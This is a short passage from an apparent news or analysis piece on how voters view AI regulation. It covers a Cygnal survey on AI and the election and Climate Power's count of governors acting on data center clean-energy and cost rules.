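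Cygnal also ran the survey that most directly connects the election to AI rules. Only 1% said AI drove their vote, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. They could choose AI companies without giving up anything else, and a "crackdown" might mean higher taxes, cheaper electricity or safety tests. The answers suggest that a politician who regulates AI companies would meet little resistance from voters, but not that many voters would punish one who didn't.

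That lets elected officials deal with data centers without regulating AI itself. Climate Power counted at least 14 Democratic governors who had already acted or proposed rules to make data centers use clean energy and cover their own costs, and nine newly elected ones who had promised similar steps. A governor who carries out such a plan will address the most common complaint about data centers.
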